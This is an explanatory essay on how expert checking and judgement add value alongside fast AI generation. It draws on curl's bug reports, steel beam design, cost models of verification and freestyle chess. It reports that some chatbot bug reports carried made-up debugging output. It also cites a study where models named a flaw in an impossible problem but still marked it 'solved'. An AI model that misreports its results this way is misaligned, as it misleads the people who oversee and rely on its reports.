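# How human expertise adds value alongside AI systems that generate solutions quickly

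## Generating, checking and judging as parts of expert work

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write a program, suggest a diagnosis, pick a chess move or draft a proof in far less time than a specialist needs to check whether the result is right. The value that human expertise adds alongside such systems depends on what is left for the specialist to do and whether doing it improves the outcome.

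The maintainers of curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, ran into this problem early. Anyone may send them a report of a suspected security flaw, and until the end of January 2026 the project paid for genuine ones. A chatbot can write such a report in seconds. One that arrived in May 2025, according to the Linux news site LWN, claimed a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. These reports can look like expert work. Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025) describes one that included debugging output, with made-up memory addresses, for functions that do not exist. Someone has to check the report to discover this. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025), curl's founder, wrote that each report occupies three or four people, for perhaps half an hour each and sometimes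 up to three hours. By early July, about 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 had turned out to be genuine.

By the first half of 2026 the reports were much better, but they had not shortened Stenberg's workday. They came at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and in *The pressure* he describes spending almost all his days on them. His work included verifying claims, assessing their importance, writing patches, working out when bugs got in, and drafting public notices.

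His list mixes three kinds of work. Generation is producing a candidate answer, such as a move, a program, a diagnosis or a proof. The bug report and the patch are both candidates. Checking, or verification, is finding out whether a candidate is correct or good enough to use. Judgement is deciding which problem to work on, what counts as a good outcome and how much an error would matter. Checking can establish that a flaw is real, but it takes judgement to decide whether the flaw is too minor to interrupt other work.

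Other writers divide the work slightly differently. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe human intent, followed by machine execution, then verification by a human who also accepts liability for the result. Chess researchers have long distinguished between finding candidate moves, comparing them and choosing one. A strong move is poor evidence of how the player, human or machine, arrived at it, but research has concentrated on the choice of move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 groups of chess studies, of which 63 examined this choice and only 12 the generation of candidates.

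### Sizing a steel beam

An engineer choosing a floor beam generates, checks and judges within a few pages. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide from Infoacier, includes a worked example for a beam that spans 5.70 m and is restrained sideways only at its supports. Generating the candidate takes one line, "Try IPE 330", which refers to a standard I-shaped steel section 330 mm deep.

Most of the rest is checking. The engineer adds up the permanent loads (the beam itself, a concrete slab, partitions) and the variable load from the use of the floor, multiplies them by safety factors of 1.35 and 1.50 respectively, and gets a design load *w* of 22.28 kN per metre. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, another online copy of the guide, gives the greatest bending moment, at mid-span, as *wL*²/8, or 90.48 kNm. Multiplying the section's plastic modulus (804.3 cm³) by the yield strength of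 the steel (235 N/mm²) gives a bending resistance of 189 kNm, about twice that moment. A novice might stop there, but the checker has to know that a beam with no restraint along its length can twist and buckle sideways before it reaches 189 kNm. The example therefore includes a separate calculation for buckling.

The last check concerns sag. The beam deflects 8.8 mm, or 1/648 of its span, and the sheet marks this "OK". That result depends on a limit that has to come from outside the calculation. A note in Infosteel's copy leaves the limit to the client, though national rules may set some. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) gives 1/250 of the span for such beams, which allows 22.8 mm, so the beam passes easily. A client with brittle glazing underneath might want 1/700 (an invented figure), which allows 8.1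 mm, so the beam fails. Choosing the limit takes judgement. Setting the safety factors did too, because although the engineer takes them from a standard, somebody once had to decide how much an error would matter.

Generating, checking and judging all draw on the same knowledge. An engineer who understands sideways buckling will propose a different beam section, will know which calculation to ask for when someone else proposes one, and can weigh a heavier beam against the inconvenience of adding a brace. A program that proposes sections replaces only the first of these uses, and may not be able to do the checking or judging.

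The structural-design framework just mentioned also automates much of the checking. It runs ten standard cases to test the calculation engine, then compares each design with preset limits on stress and deflection. Its designers expect errors in the engine, in the language model's reading of the brief, and in compliance with the building code. Misreadings of the brief seem the hardest for automatic checks to catch. If the model misreads the span as 5.07 m, a beam of the wrong length can pass every later test.

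Language models are now very good at generating solutions to mechanics problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, tested 14 of them. Four solved all 52 standard problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 harder ones in each of three runs, with at most 45 minutes per problem and no tools.

Yang and Wang also built 30 pairs of problems, each with a sound version and a version made impossible by changing a single figure or assumption. Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model named the flaw in its text and gave numbers for a corrected problem, but still entered "solved" in the status field. Eight of them concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down. According to the mechanics, the beam's left end lifts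 by 3.49 mm, but a gauge reading in the problem puts that end 2.84 mm lower. The models disregarded the reading and solved the rest. Software that reads only the status field passes the numbers along, but an engineer who reads the whole reply can see what the models did and ask whether the gauge is broken or the assumption about the bed is wrong.

The experiment also bears on whether generating and checking are separate abilities in machines. Across the 14 models, the two were loosely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.70). But GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 harder problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. I would not rely heavily on any single rate, since Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs and then 12 in a fourth. The failure to reject impossible problems also partly reflects how the researchers worded the question.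 When they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" as a possible status and asked for the defect, Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30, but the number of sound problems it solved fell from 24 to 19.

For people the dependence may be reversed, with the ability to check work coming from having done it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that a junior lawyer learns to spot a bad contract by drafting contracts and getting them wrong, so a firm that hands all drafting to AI eventually has nobody who can review it. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. If the argument holds, generating, checking and judging can be separated on any given day, but much less so over a career.

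### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose an expert working alone scores 60 out of 100 on a test, an AI alone scores 80, and the expert using the AI scores 75. The AI has raised the expert's score by 15 points, but using the AI's answers unchanged would have scored 5 points higher still.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, keep these two comparisons apart. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write *P* for performance, *H* for the human and *A* for the artificial system, which gives:

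- augmentation: *P*(*H*+*A*) − *P*(*H*) = 75 − 60 = +15
- synergy: *P*(*H*+*A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)} = 75 − 80 = −5

The example is therefore augmentation without synergy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy as the final answer being right more often than both the human's own answer and the machine's. The following breakdown of 100 cases, also invented, shows one way the five-point difference could arise.

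| Who is right alone | Cases | Expert with AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 17 |
| Only the expert | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The expert corrected the machine 8 times and rejected a right answer 13 times. With these numbers, synergy requires more corrections than wrongly rejected answers. An expert who always knew which answer to trust would have reached 90, so the expert in the example does have something to add, but lacks the ability to tell when to overrule the machine.

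Real experiments have produced both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which fits both results but remains a hypothesis.

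A study that never measures the AI alone cannot show synergy. In the example, the expert scored 60 and the combination scored 75. If the AI alone would have scored 70, the combination beat both, but if it would have scored 80, adding the expert made the result worse. Without the AI's score, the study's data would be the same in both cases. That score is often missing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI.

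Sometimes no such score makes sense, for instance when the outcome is how much a person has learned. Augmentation is also the right measure where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, because the AI can't be used alone. Neither measure includes the expert's time. Whether an hour of checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how serious its errors are.

### Two opposed expectations

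Fast generation may make expert checking more valuable. Catalini and colleagues argue this using a model with two costs. The cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human hours and on how long mistakes take to show up. The amount of output that anyone can safely rely on therefore grows only as fast as the checking, which makes the ability to check a result, and the willingness to answer for it, the scarce resource. They deduce this from the model and do not measure it. Curl's experience is consistent with it. In slides presented in 2026, Stenberg credited AI analysers with finding mistakes that no other tool finds, but added that they "still need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

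An opposing view is that better machines make the expert's contribution small or even harmful. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when a machine is much stronger than a person at a particular decision, each improvement in the machine leaves the person fewer wrong answers to correct but just as many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They call human intervention here an "asymmetric error channel", though they allow that people may stay useful in setting objectives, selecting tools and handling exceptions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same worry to research, citing Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier finding that human involvement frequently lowered performance when the AI was already better than the human. Appointing someone to oversee an AI system also does not guarantee effective oversight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's 2022 survey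 of 41 government policies that require people to supervise algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require.

Both arguments assume that machines keep improving. If an AI is right 98 times in 100, an expert who reviews those hundred answers can correct at most two and could spoil 98, so the case for expert review looks weak. But if the AI produces 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them are wrong, and somebody may badly need to know which. The disagreement is over whether a person can find those 200 without too much time or expense and without damaging the other 9,800. That seems most likely where the person has information that the machine lacks, such as the state of the gauge or what the client wants under the beam. It seems least likely in chess, where every relevant fact is on the board and the rules define winning.

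## What checking costs and when it pays

Checking an AI system's answers saves time only if checking them and replacing the ones that fail takes less time than doing the tasks by hand. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. It measures everything in minutes of an expert's time.

Suppose a task takes the expert *T* minutes by hand. Getting an answer from the AI takes *g* minutes, checking it takes *v* minutes, and the AI is right with probability *p*. For now, assume that the check never errs and that the expert redoes by hand any answer that fails. The average time with the AI is

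*g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*T*

and this is less than *T* whenever *g* + *v* < *pT*.

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to solve a problem alone (*T*), the AI takes 1 minute to generate a solution (*g*), and the expert takes 20 minutes to check it (*v*). If the AI is right 70% of the time, the work takes 1 + 20 + 18 = 39 minutes on average, which saves 21. If it is right only 30% of the time, the work takes 1 + 20 + 42 = 63 minutes on average, which loses 3. The break-even point is 35%. Cutting *g* to zero would save only one more minute, while halving *v* would save ten.

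Quick checks also make an inaccurate AI worth using. If a check takes one minute, the break-even accuracy falls to 2/60, or about 3%. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes the general point that an unreliable AI is acceptable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating one. When an answer fails, the expert can also ask again instead of redoing the work by hand. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, asking until an answer passes takes (*g* + *v*)/*p* minutes on average. With a one-minute check and an AI that is right one time in ten, that average is 20 minutes, compared with 56 for trying once and doing the work by hand if the answer fails. The saving shrinks if the AI keeps making the same mistake, because the attempts are then not independent.

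### Wrong answers that pass the check

Real checks miss things. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that pass, and let *L* be the loss from using a wrong answer, again in minutes. The expert now has three options, with these average costs:

- do the task by hand: *T*
- use the AI's answer unchecked: *g* + (1 − *p*)*L*
- check the AI's answer: *g* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *a*)*T* + *aL*]

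Subtracting the last cost from the one above it shows that checking beats accepting unchecked when

*v* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)(*L* − *T*)

The right side is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the benefit of catching it. That benefit is *L* − *T* because the expert avoids the loss but has to redo the task.

If *L* = 600 and *a* = 0.2, the right side is about 130 minutes at *p* = 0.7, so a 20-minute check is well worth doing. At *p* = 0.98, the right side is only about 9 minutes, and the same check takes more time than it saves.

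Checking the AI's answer has to be better than ignoring the AI, as well as better than using the answer unchecked. With the same numbers, the average time for each option, in minutes, is as follows.

| AI is right | By hand | AI unchecked | AI checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 421 | 139 |
| 70% | 60 | 181 | 71 |
| 90% | 60 | 61 | 38 |
| 98% | 60 | 13 | 24 |

When the AI is 70% accurate, the expert does best without it, because six answers in a hundred are wrong but still pass the check, and each of those adds ten hours. Checking the AI's answers takes the least time overall only when its accuracy is between about 77% and 95%. Below that range, the errors the check misses add too much time, and above it, there are too few errors to justify checking.

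A better generator therefore lowers the value of each check, unless the stakes rise. If a wrong answer wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, a check at *p* = 0.98 would be worth up to 95 minutes. The stakes may well rise, because people tend to give more important work to a system that has worked well for them. They may also give it harder tasks, where *p* is lower again.

An expert adds value by lowering *v* or *a*. At *p* = 0.7, someone who misses 5% of wrong answers instead of 20% cuts the average time for checked work from 71 minutes to 47, which makes the AI worth using. At *p* = 0.98, speed matters more. Even a check that caught every error would save less than 11 minutes on average, so a flawless 20-minute check takes more time than it saves, while a five-minute check that misses a fifth of the errors saves more than it takes. Knowing where errors are likely, as the engineer did with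 sideways buckling, helps lower both *v* and *a*.

The formulas assume that redone work is always correct, and treating the expert as infallible biases the comparison against the AI. If the expert's own work is wrong 10% of the time and nobody notices, the average total for working by hand rises from 60 minutes to 120. The total for checked AI work at *p* = 0.7 is 86 minutes, so using the AI is now the better choice.

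They also assume no false rejections, and dropping this assumption hurts the expert. If a share *r* of right answers fail the check, each one costs an unnecessary *T* minutes, and the condition becomes

*v* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)(*L* − *T*) − *prT*

With *r* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.98, the maximum value of a check falls from about 9 minutes to under 3. With *r* = 0.15, that value is negative, so the check would do harm even if it took no time. This arithmetic underlies Ciancarini and Pareschi's warning about overruling a much stronger machine.

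The false acceptance rate may not stay fixed either. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to see. At *p* = 0.98, a rise in *a* from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the value of a check, to about 4 minutes. The expert also has to know *p* to make the choice, and learning it takes some checking. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions several consulting projects meant to estimate whether a language model's error rate was acceptable.

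### The limit on total speed

Suppose a team spends 30% of its time checking and the rest generating. If checking takes as long as before, then even with instant generation each job takes 30% of its former time, so the team's output can rise to at most about 3.3 times its old level (1/0.3).

Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If checking takes a share *c* of the time and generation becomes *s* times faster, total output rises by a factor of

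1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*)

Most of the gain from faster generation comes early. With *c* = 0.3, generating ten times faster gives 2.7 times the output, and generating a hundred times faster gives just under 3.3 times. After that, only faster checking helps much, and halving the checking time doubles the ceiling to 6.7 times.

The ceiling on output drops if the AI's work takes longer to check than the team's own. People who have just written a program know why each part is there, but a reader has to work it out. If checking took twice as long, it would take 60% of the time the whole job used to take, and output could rise by at most a factor of 1.7. A team can exceed the ceiling by hiring more checkers or by checking less carefully, but checking less carefully raises *a* and leads to later losses from wrong answers.

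### Searching with a fixed budget for checks

Research with AI often takes the form of a search, in which a system generates many candidates and somebody or something picks out the good ones. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate discoveries, verifies them, keeps the ones that pass and retrains on what it has kept. With a budget *B* for each round, and a cost per candidate of *c* to generate and *τ* to verify, the number of candidates it can process is

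*N* = *B* / (*c* + *τ*)

When new discoveries are rare, their expected number is roughly *NrM*, where *r* is the chance that a genuine discovery passes the check and *M* is the share of candidates that are both valid and new.

With the times from the earlier example, 2,100 minutes covers 100 candidates. Instant generation would raise that to 105, while ten-minute checks would raise it to 190. When verifying takes far longer than generating, the rate of checking limits discovery. The calculation assumes that every candidate gets a check. A system could instead rank its candidates and send only the most promising ones to an expert, but Avestimehr and colleagues point out that the best split between generating and checking then depends on how good the ranking is, so no general formula gives it.

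Their model also has a consequence for how accurate the checks must be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are genuine finds, that all of these pass, and that wrong answers may make up at most a tenth of what the system accepts. Then about 11 of the 900 wrong candidates can slip through, a false acceptance rate of 1.2%. Later, when the easy finds have run out and only 10 in 1,000 are genuine, the system can afford about one error in 990, or 0.1%. In general the false acceptance rate has to satisfy

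*a* ≤ *rMf* / (*U*(1 − *f*))

where *U* is the share of candidates that are wrong and *f* is the tolerated share of wrong answers among those accepted. A checker that was good enough at the start can become inadequate without getting any worse. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the "contamination trap". False rejections do less damage, since a valid candidate that fails today may turn up again. A wrong answer that passes stays in the collection, and retraining on it can make the system produce it more often.

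In the small model, progress made checks less valuable because a better AI is right more often on a fixed kind of task, which raises *p*. In a search for new results, success uses up the easy finds, so the share of candidates that are right can fall even while the generator stays as good as it was. Checks can then become more valuable.

Each new discovery also takes more candidates to find as the search goes on. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the *j*-th easiest discovery appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*j*^α, with α greater than 1. If a steady share of candidates is valid and passes, finding *D* different discoveries takes on the order of *D*^α candidates. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries require about a hundred times as many candidates, because most of the valid ones are repeats. Their cost formula covers only generation, but if an expert has to check every candidate,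 the hours of checking grow at the same rate.

Experts can do more for such a search than check its results. The model splits the gain from human help into three factors, guidance, verification and generation, and multiplies them. Suppose that 1% of 100 AI candidates are new and valid and that 60% of those pass review, giving 0.6 discoveries on average. If an expert steers the AI to a better area, raising the 1% to 3%, and better review raises the 60% to 90%, the average becomes 2.7. If the expert also contributes an idea that proves valid, the total is 3.7, about six times the original. Without the guidance, it would be 1.9. These numbers are again invented, and the sixfold gain doesn't account for the expert's time. The theorems also describe a simplified process, and Avestimehr and colleagues list correlated errors and slow verification among their omissions.

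### Paying for the same check many times

A scientific paper usually has to be checked many times, because each reader who wants to rely on it has to decide whether to believe it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that checking therefore takes far more work than it seems to. An author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reader then has to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions and judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

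Ma thinks prose makes checking harder because it turns a network of claims and evidence into a linear sequence. A limitation may appear in one paragraph while the claim it weakens appears without qualification in another. An AI-written paper may never have had a worked-out structure for the reader to recover.

Suppose 200 people each spend three hours checking a paper, 600 hours in all. If the author spent 20 hours laying out the argument more clearly and this saved each reader one hour, the field would save a net 180 hours. Ma proposes "blueprints" for this purpose, diagrams that list a project's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and show which of them support or contradict which. They would accompany the paper, and Ma has built a prototype. Making a blueprint takes expert judgement about how to break up an argument, so the proposal moves some expert work from readers to authors.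 Readers would still have to decide for themselves whether a result is new or important.

Ma worries that the volume of papers will outrun the people available to check them. The system holds up only while the total work of checking papers stays within the field's review capacity. The labour of writing a paper used to keep the number down. Ma cites signs of strain, including an October 2025 decision by the main preprint archive for computer science to accept survey articles only after they had passed peer review. Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about the economy as a whole.

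Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI will solve the problem by doing the checking as well. The first is that people who profit from publishing in bulk will keep using cheap, error-prone systems, no matter how good the best ones become. This seems right. The second is that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better verifier still has to check them one by one. This argument is weaker, because a program that checks papers well could run on thousands of them at once. It holds only if automated checks stay poor. Ma cites recent tests in which such checks missed too many serious errors to serve as a filter, but future systems could do better.

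### When checking is easier than solving

The effort needed to check an answer varies widely between tasks, and is sometimes far less than the effort needed to find it. Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. RSA encryption relies on how wide this gap becomes for numbers hundreds of digits long. Substituting a proposed solution into a differential equation likewise shows whether it works, however someone arrived at it.

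In July 2026 a mathematical discovery gave an extreme example. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using polynomials. It held that if such a map is reversible in a small region around every point, it is reversible as a whole. According to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude Fable 5 about it and received a counterexample. The map takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

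- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Confirming this takes only school arithmetic. For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The remaining step is to show that the map is reversible near every point, which follows if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant, and here it is −2.

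The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an "extremely quick verification" of something that looks like a miracle. For a map of this size, the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must vanish. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. The check did not explain the apparent miracle, and he wrote the post to work through a geometric explanation that others had since supplied.

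The check was quick partly because the AI had found a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all maps. If the AI had produced a proof that the conjecture was true, mathematicians would have had to follow an argument covering every possible map, unless the proof was written in a form that a proof checker could confirm.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei ranks tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku is at the easy end. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, because the natural way to check the sum is to do it again. Checking somebody else's data-processing code can also take as long as writing it. At the hard end, fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good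 for people in general would take years.

One of Wei's examples is less convincing. He says that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team of engineers years. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but cannot tell whether the site stores passwords safely or can handle ten times the traffic. The quick check has a high false acceptance rate for the most damaging faults, and it takes an expert to notice that "works" can also mean that the site is secure and can handle growth.

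Preparation can make checking faster. A marker with the answer key to a mathematics competition needs only seconds per answer, and a programmer with good test cases can run a program instead of reading it. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but only once, as would be true of the blueprints in Ma. An expert can therefore lower *v* for thousands of later answers without looking at any of them. But if the expert overlooks a kind of fault when writing the tests, it will pass every time.

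Wei then proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He reasons that modern systems learn partly by reinforcement, in which developers reward outputs that score well, and any reliable way of checking solutions can supply the score. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and people can rank solutions from better to worse. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes programs and improves the ones that score best, has worked on such problems, including finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

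As evidence, he points out that AI has already solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers choose benchmarks they can mark quickly, which leaves few hard-to-check ones for comparison. The mechanism is still plausible. Where checks are quick and reliable, developers can use them to train the AI until few errors remain, and the value of another human check falls with *p*. Expert checking would then matter most where it is slow or where experts disagree about the answer, which is also where it is hardest to show that the expert was right.

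### Checking a chess move

Some of a chess engine's findings are easy to verify and others are hard. Suppose an engine finds a forced mate in three moves, and Black has two legal replies each time. The engine supplies White's moves, so a player can verify the mate by following only four lines. Someone solving the position from scratch also has to consider White's other moves. If White has 30 legal moves each turn, there are up to 108,000 lines, although a strong player would dismiss most of them at a glance.

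A quiet move is one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. To confirm that such a move is the best one, a player has to examine the alternatives and the opponent's replies to them, which may take as much analysis as finding the move did. It is easier to confirm that a move does not lose a piece straight away. A player can often do this within a minute or two, and for some purposes that is enough.

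Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* that the time needed to play chess perfectly on an *n*×*n* board grows exponentially with *n*, whatever method the player uses.

The result covers checking as well as solving. If somebody had a quick way to check whether a given move wins, they could apply it to every legal move and either find a winning move or learn that there is none. The number of legal moves grows much more slowly than exponentially as the board gets larger, so this would be a quick way to solve the game, which the theorem rules out. There is therefore no quick check for the worst positions on large boards. Sudoku remains easy to check on a grid of any size because a completed grid contains everything the checker needs.

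The theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't establish how hard chess is on the ordinary 64-square board. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, an online catalogue of such results, lists ordinary chess as a finite game. In principle, an enormous table could hold the right move for every position, and checking a move would mean looking it up. The theorem also concerns the hardest positions, which may not resemble those that arise in play.

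The number of possible moves doesn't prove that chess is hard. Fraenkel made this point with nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. Moderately large games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet a short calculation gives the winning strategy. Nobody has found anything comparable for chess. According to *Solving chess*, complete solutions exist only as tables for endgames. A player can check a move in those positions by looking it up. In most other positions, a player who doubts an engine's quiet move has to analyse the alternatives, usually with an engine's help.

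## Teams of people and chess engines from 1998 to today

Some chess competitions let both sides consult an engine during the game. They began in 1998, when the best engines and the best human players were about equal. They continue now that engines are far stronger, so their results show how a person's contribution changes as engines improve.

After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, proposed that people and computers play chess as partners. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he wanted them to create "the highest level of chess ever played". He called this advanced chess. Contests between people and computers were still close at the time. Kasparov later wrote that these contests were fascinating for about ten years, with computers too weak before 1994 and too strong after 2004.

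Garry Kasparov tried advanced chess in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Both players used the engine Fritz 5 and had an hour each per game. In two of the six games, they could also consult a database of a million earlier games. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov said afterwards that an advanced chess game is over once someone has a winning position, because a player using an engine rarely spoils one.

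Both players in the León match were grandmasters using the same engine, Fritz, so the match could not show whether a weaker player with Fritz, or Fritz alone, would have done as well. Freestyle chess, which followed a few years later, allowed both comparisons because it was open to anyone, including grandmasters, amateurs, teams with several computers, and engines playing by themselves.

### The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008

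The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, on the internet chess server Playchess. Prizes totaled 132,000 euros. Most entrants played under an alias.

| Event | Winner | Who was playing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZackS | Two amateurs from the United States |
| 2 | Zorchamp | The engine Hydra |
| 3 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka |
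| 4 | Xakru | Jiří Dufek, Czechia |
| 5 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark |
| 6 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich again |
| 7 | Ibermax | Anson Williams, England |
| 8 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, Italy |

Centaur teams won seven of the eight events, and an engine, Zorchamp, won the other. How strongly this record supports centaurs depends on who entered. If nine entrants in ten were centaurs, they would win about seven events in eight even if the people added nothing.

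### What the person did

Freestyle players prepared their openings before the game. Engines of that time often misjudged positions that arise soon after the opening, so a player with days to search could find lines that looked fine after a short search but bad after a long one. The player saved these lines in a file and hoped that an opponent with only minutes to search would play one.

Once the game went beyond the stored openings, the player picked two or three candidate moves and had the engine check each for tactical errors. The engine often rated two moves as equal, and the player then chose the one that suited a longer-term plan.

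Players could also help an engine look further ahead. If each extra half-move (one side's turn) of depth doubles the engine's work, searching ten half-moves deeper takes 1,024 times as long. A player who can guess the next ten half-moves can instead enter them on an analysis board and start a new search from there, which takes about as long as the first. Because the guess may be wrong, the player then steps back through the line and has the engine look for improvements for each side.

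A player with several engines can compare their evaluations. Engines evaluate positions differently, so if two of them rate the same move as best, the player can usually play it quickly. If one rates a move highly and the other rates it as bad, the position probably deserves more time.

Teams had little time in the fastest PAL/CSS events, where each side got 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, or 75 minutes for a 60-move game. A team that spent 30 seconds on each of 40 routine moves would have 55 minutes for the other 20, or nearly three minutes each. With three computers, it could use that time to analyse its favourite move on one, the main alternative on another and the reply it feared most on the third.

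In much of this work, the person proposed an idea and the engine checked it, the reverse of an expert reviewing a chatbot's answer. The person used their judgement to decide which positions were worth searching.

### Did a better process beat better players?

ZackS, a team of two amateurs using three computers, won the first PAL/CSS event against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded, "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination also beat a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

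People still cite this lesson in arguments about working with AI, but it rests on one tournament, and the result has other possible explanations.

Kasparov's account suggests that the winning amateurs did not have better hardware than their rivals. He describes groups of strong grandmasters working with several computers at once, and says other participants had more computing power than the winners. But he gives no figures, and nobody replayed the event with the computers swapped, so a hardware advantage can't be ruled out.

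Using several engines may have mattered more than how the amateurs used them. Comparing engines is part of a good process, but a short program can also do it by running three engines and playing the move that most of them select. If comparing engines was the main advantage, the amateurs' process was better but didn't need a person.

The result may also have been luck. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Suppose two equal teams play eight games, and games between them are drawn half the time. The standard deviation of a team's score is then one point, so a 5–3 result is ordinary. But 5–3 is also the expected score for a team that is 89 points stronger. Eight games are too few to tell these cases apart, and a knockout match or short final often has fewer.

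"Weak human" is also a misleading description. The winners were weak at chess compared with grandmasters, but they were experts in using chess software.

Later events give some support to the idea that using engines is a lasting skill. Riccio, who won the eighth PAL/CSS event, also won a ChessBase freestyle tournament in 2008 and two editions of a cup on another server. Williams, who won the seventh, belonged to the four-person team Intagrand, which headed a rating list of freestyle players for 2010 to 2014. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such repeated success, but better hardware could if they kept buying it.

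### Comparing the moves

Tournament results are few, but each game contains dozens of moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used them to compare freestyle teams with engines playing alone. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, ran the engine Stockfish 4 on every position to a depth of 19 half-moves and measured three things:

- how often the entrant played the move that Stockfish preferred
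- how much value the entrant's moves lost on average, in Stockfish's estimate
- the same loss, scaled down when one side was already well ahead, because players lose more value per move in such positions

When calculating the two measures of loss, Regan left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The full study has 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves. For 2005 to 2008, he compared 850 data points from the PAL/CSS events with 849 from engines playing alone. Of the engine-only points, 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from matches run by the engine-testing group CEGT.

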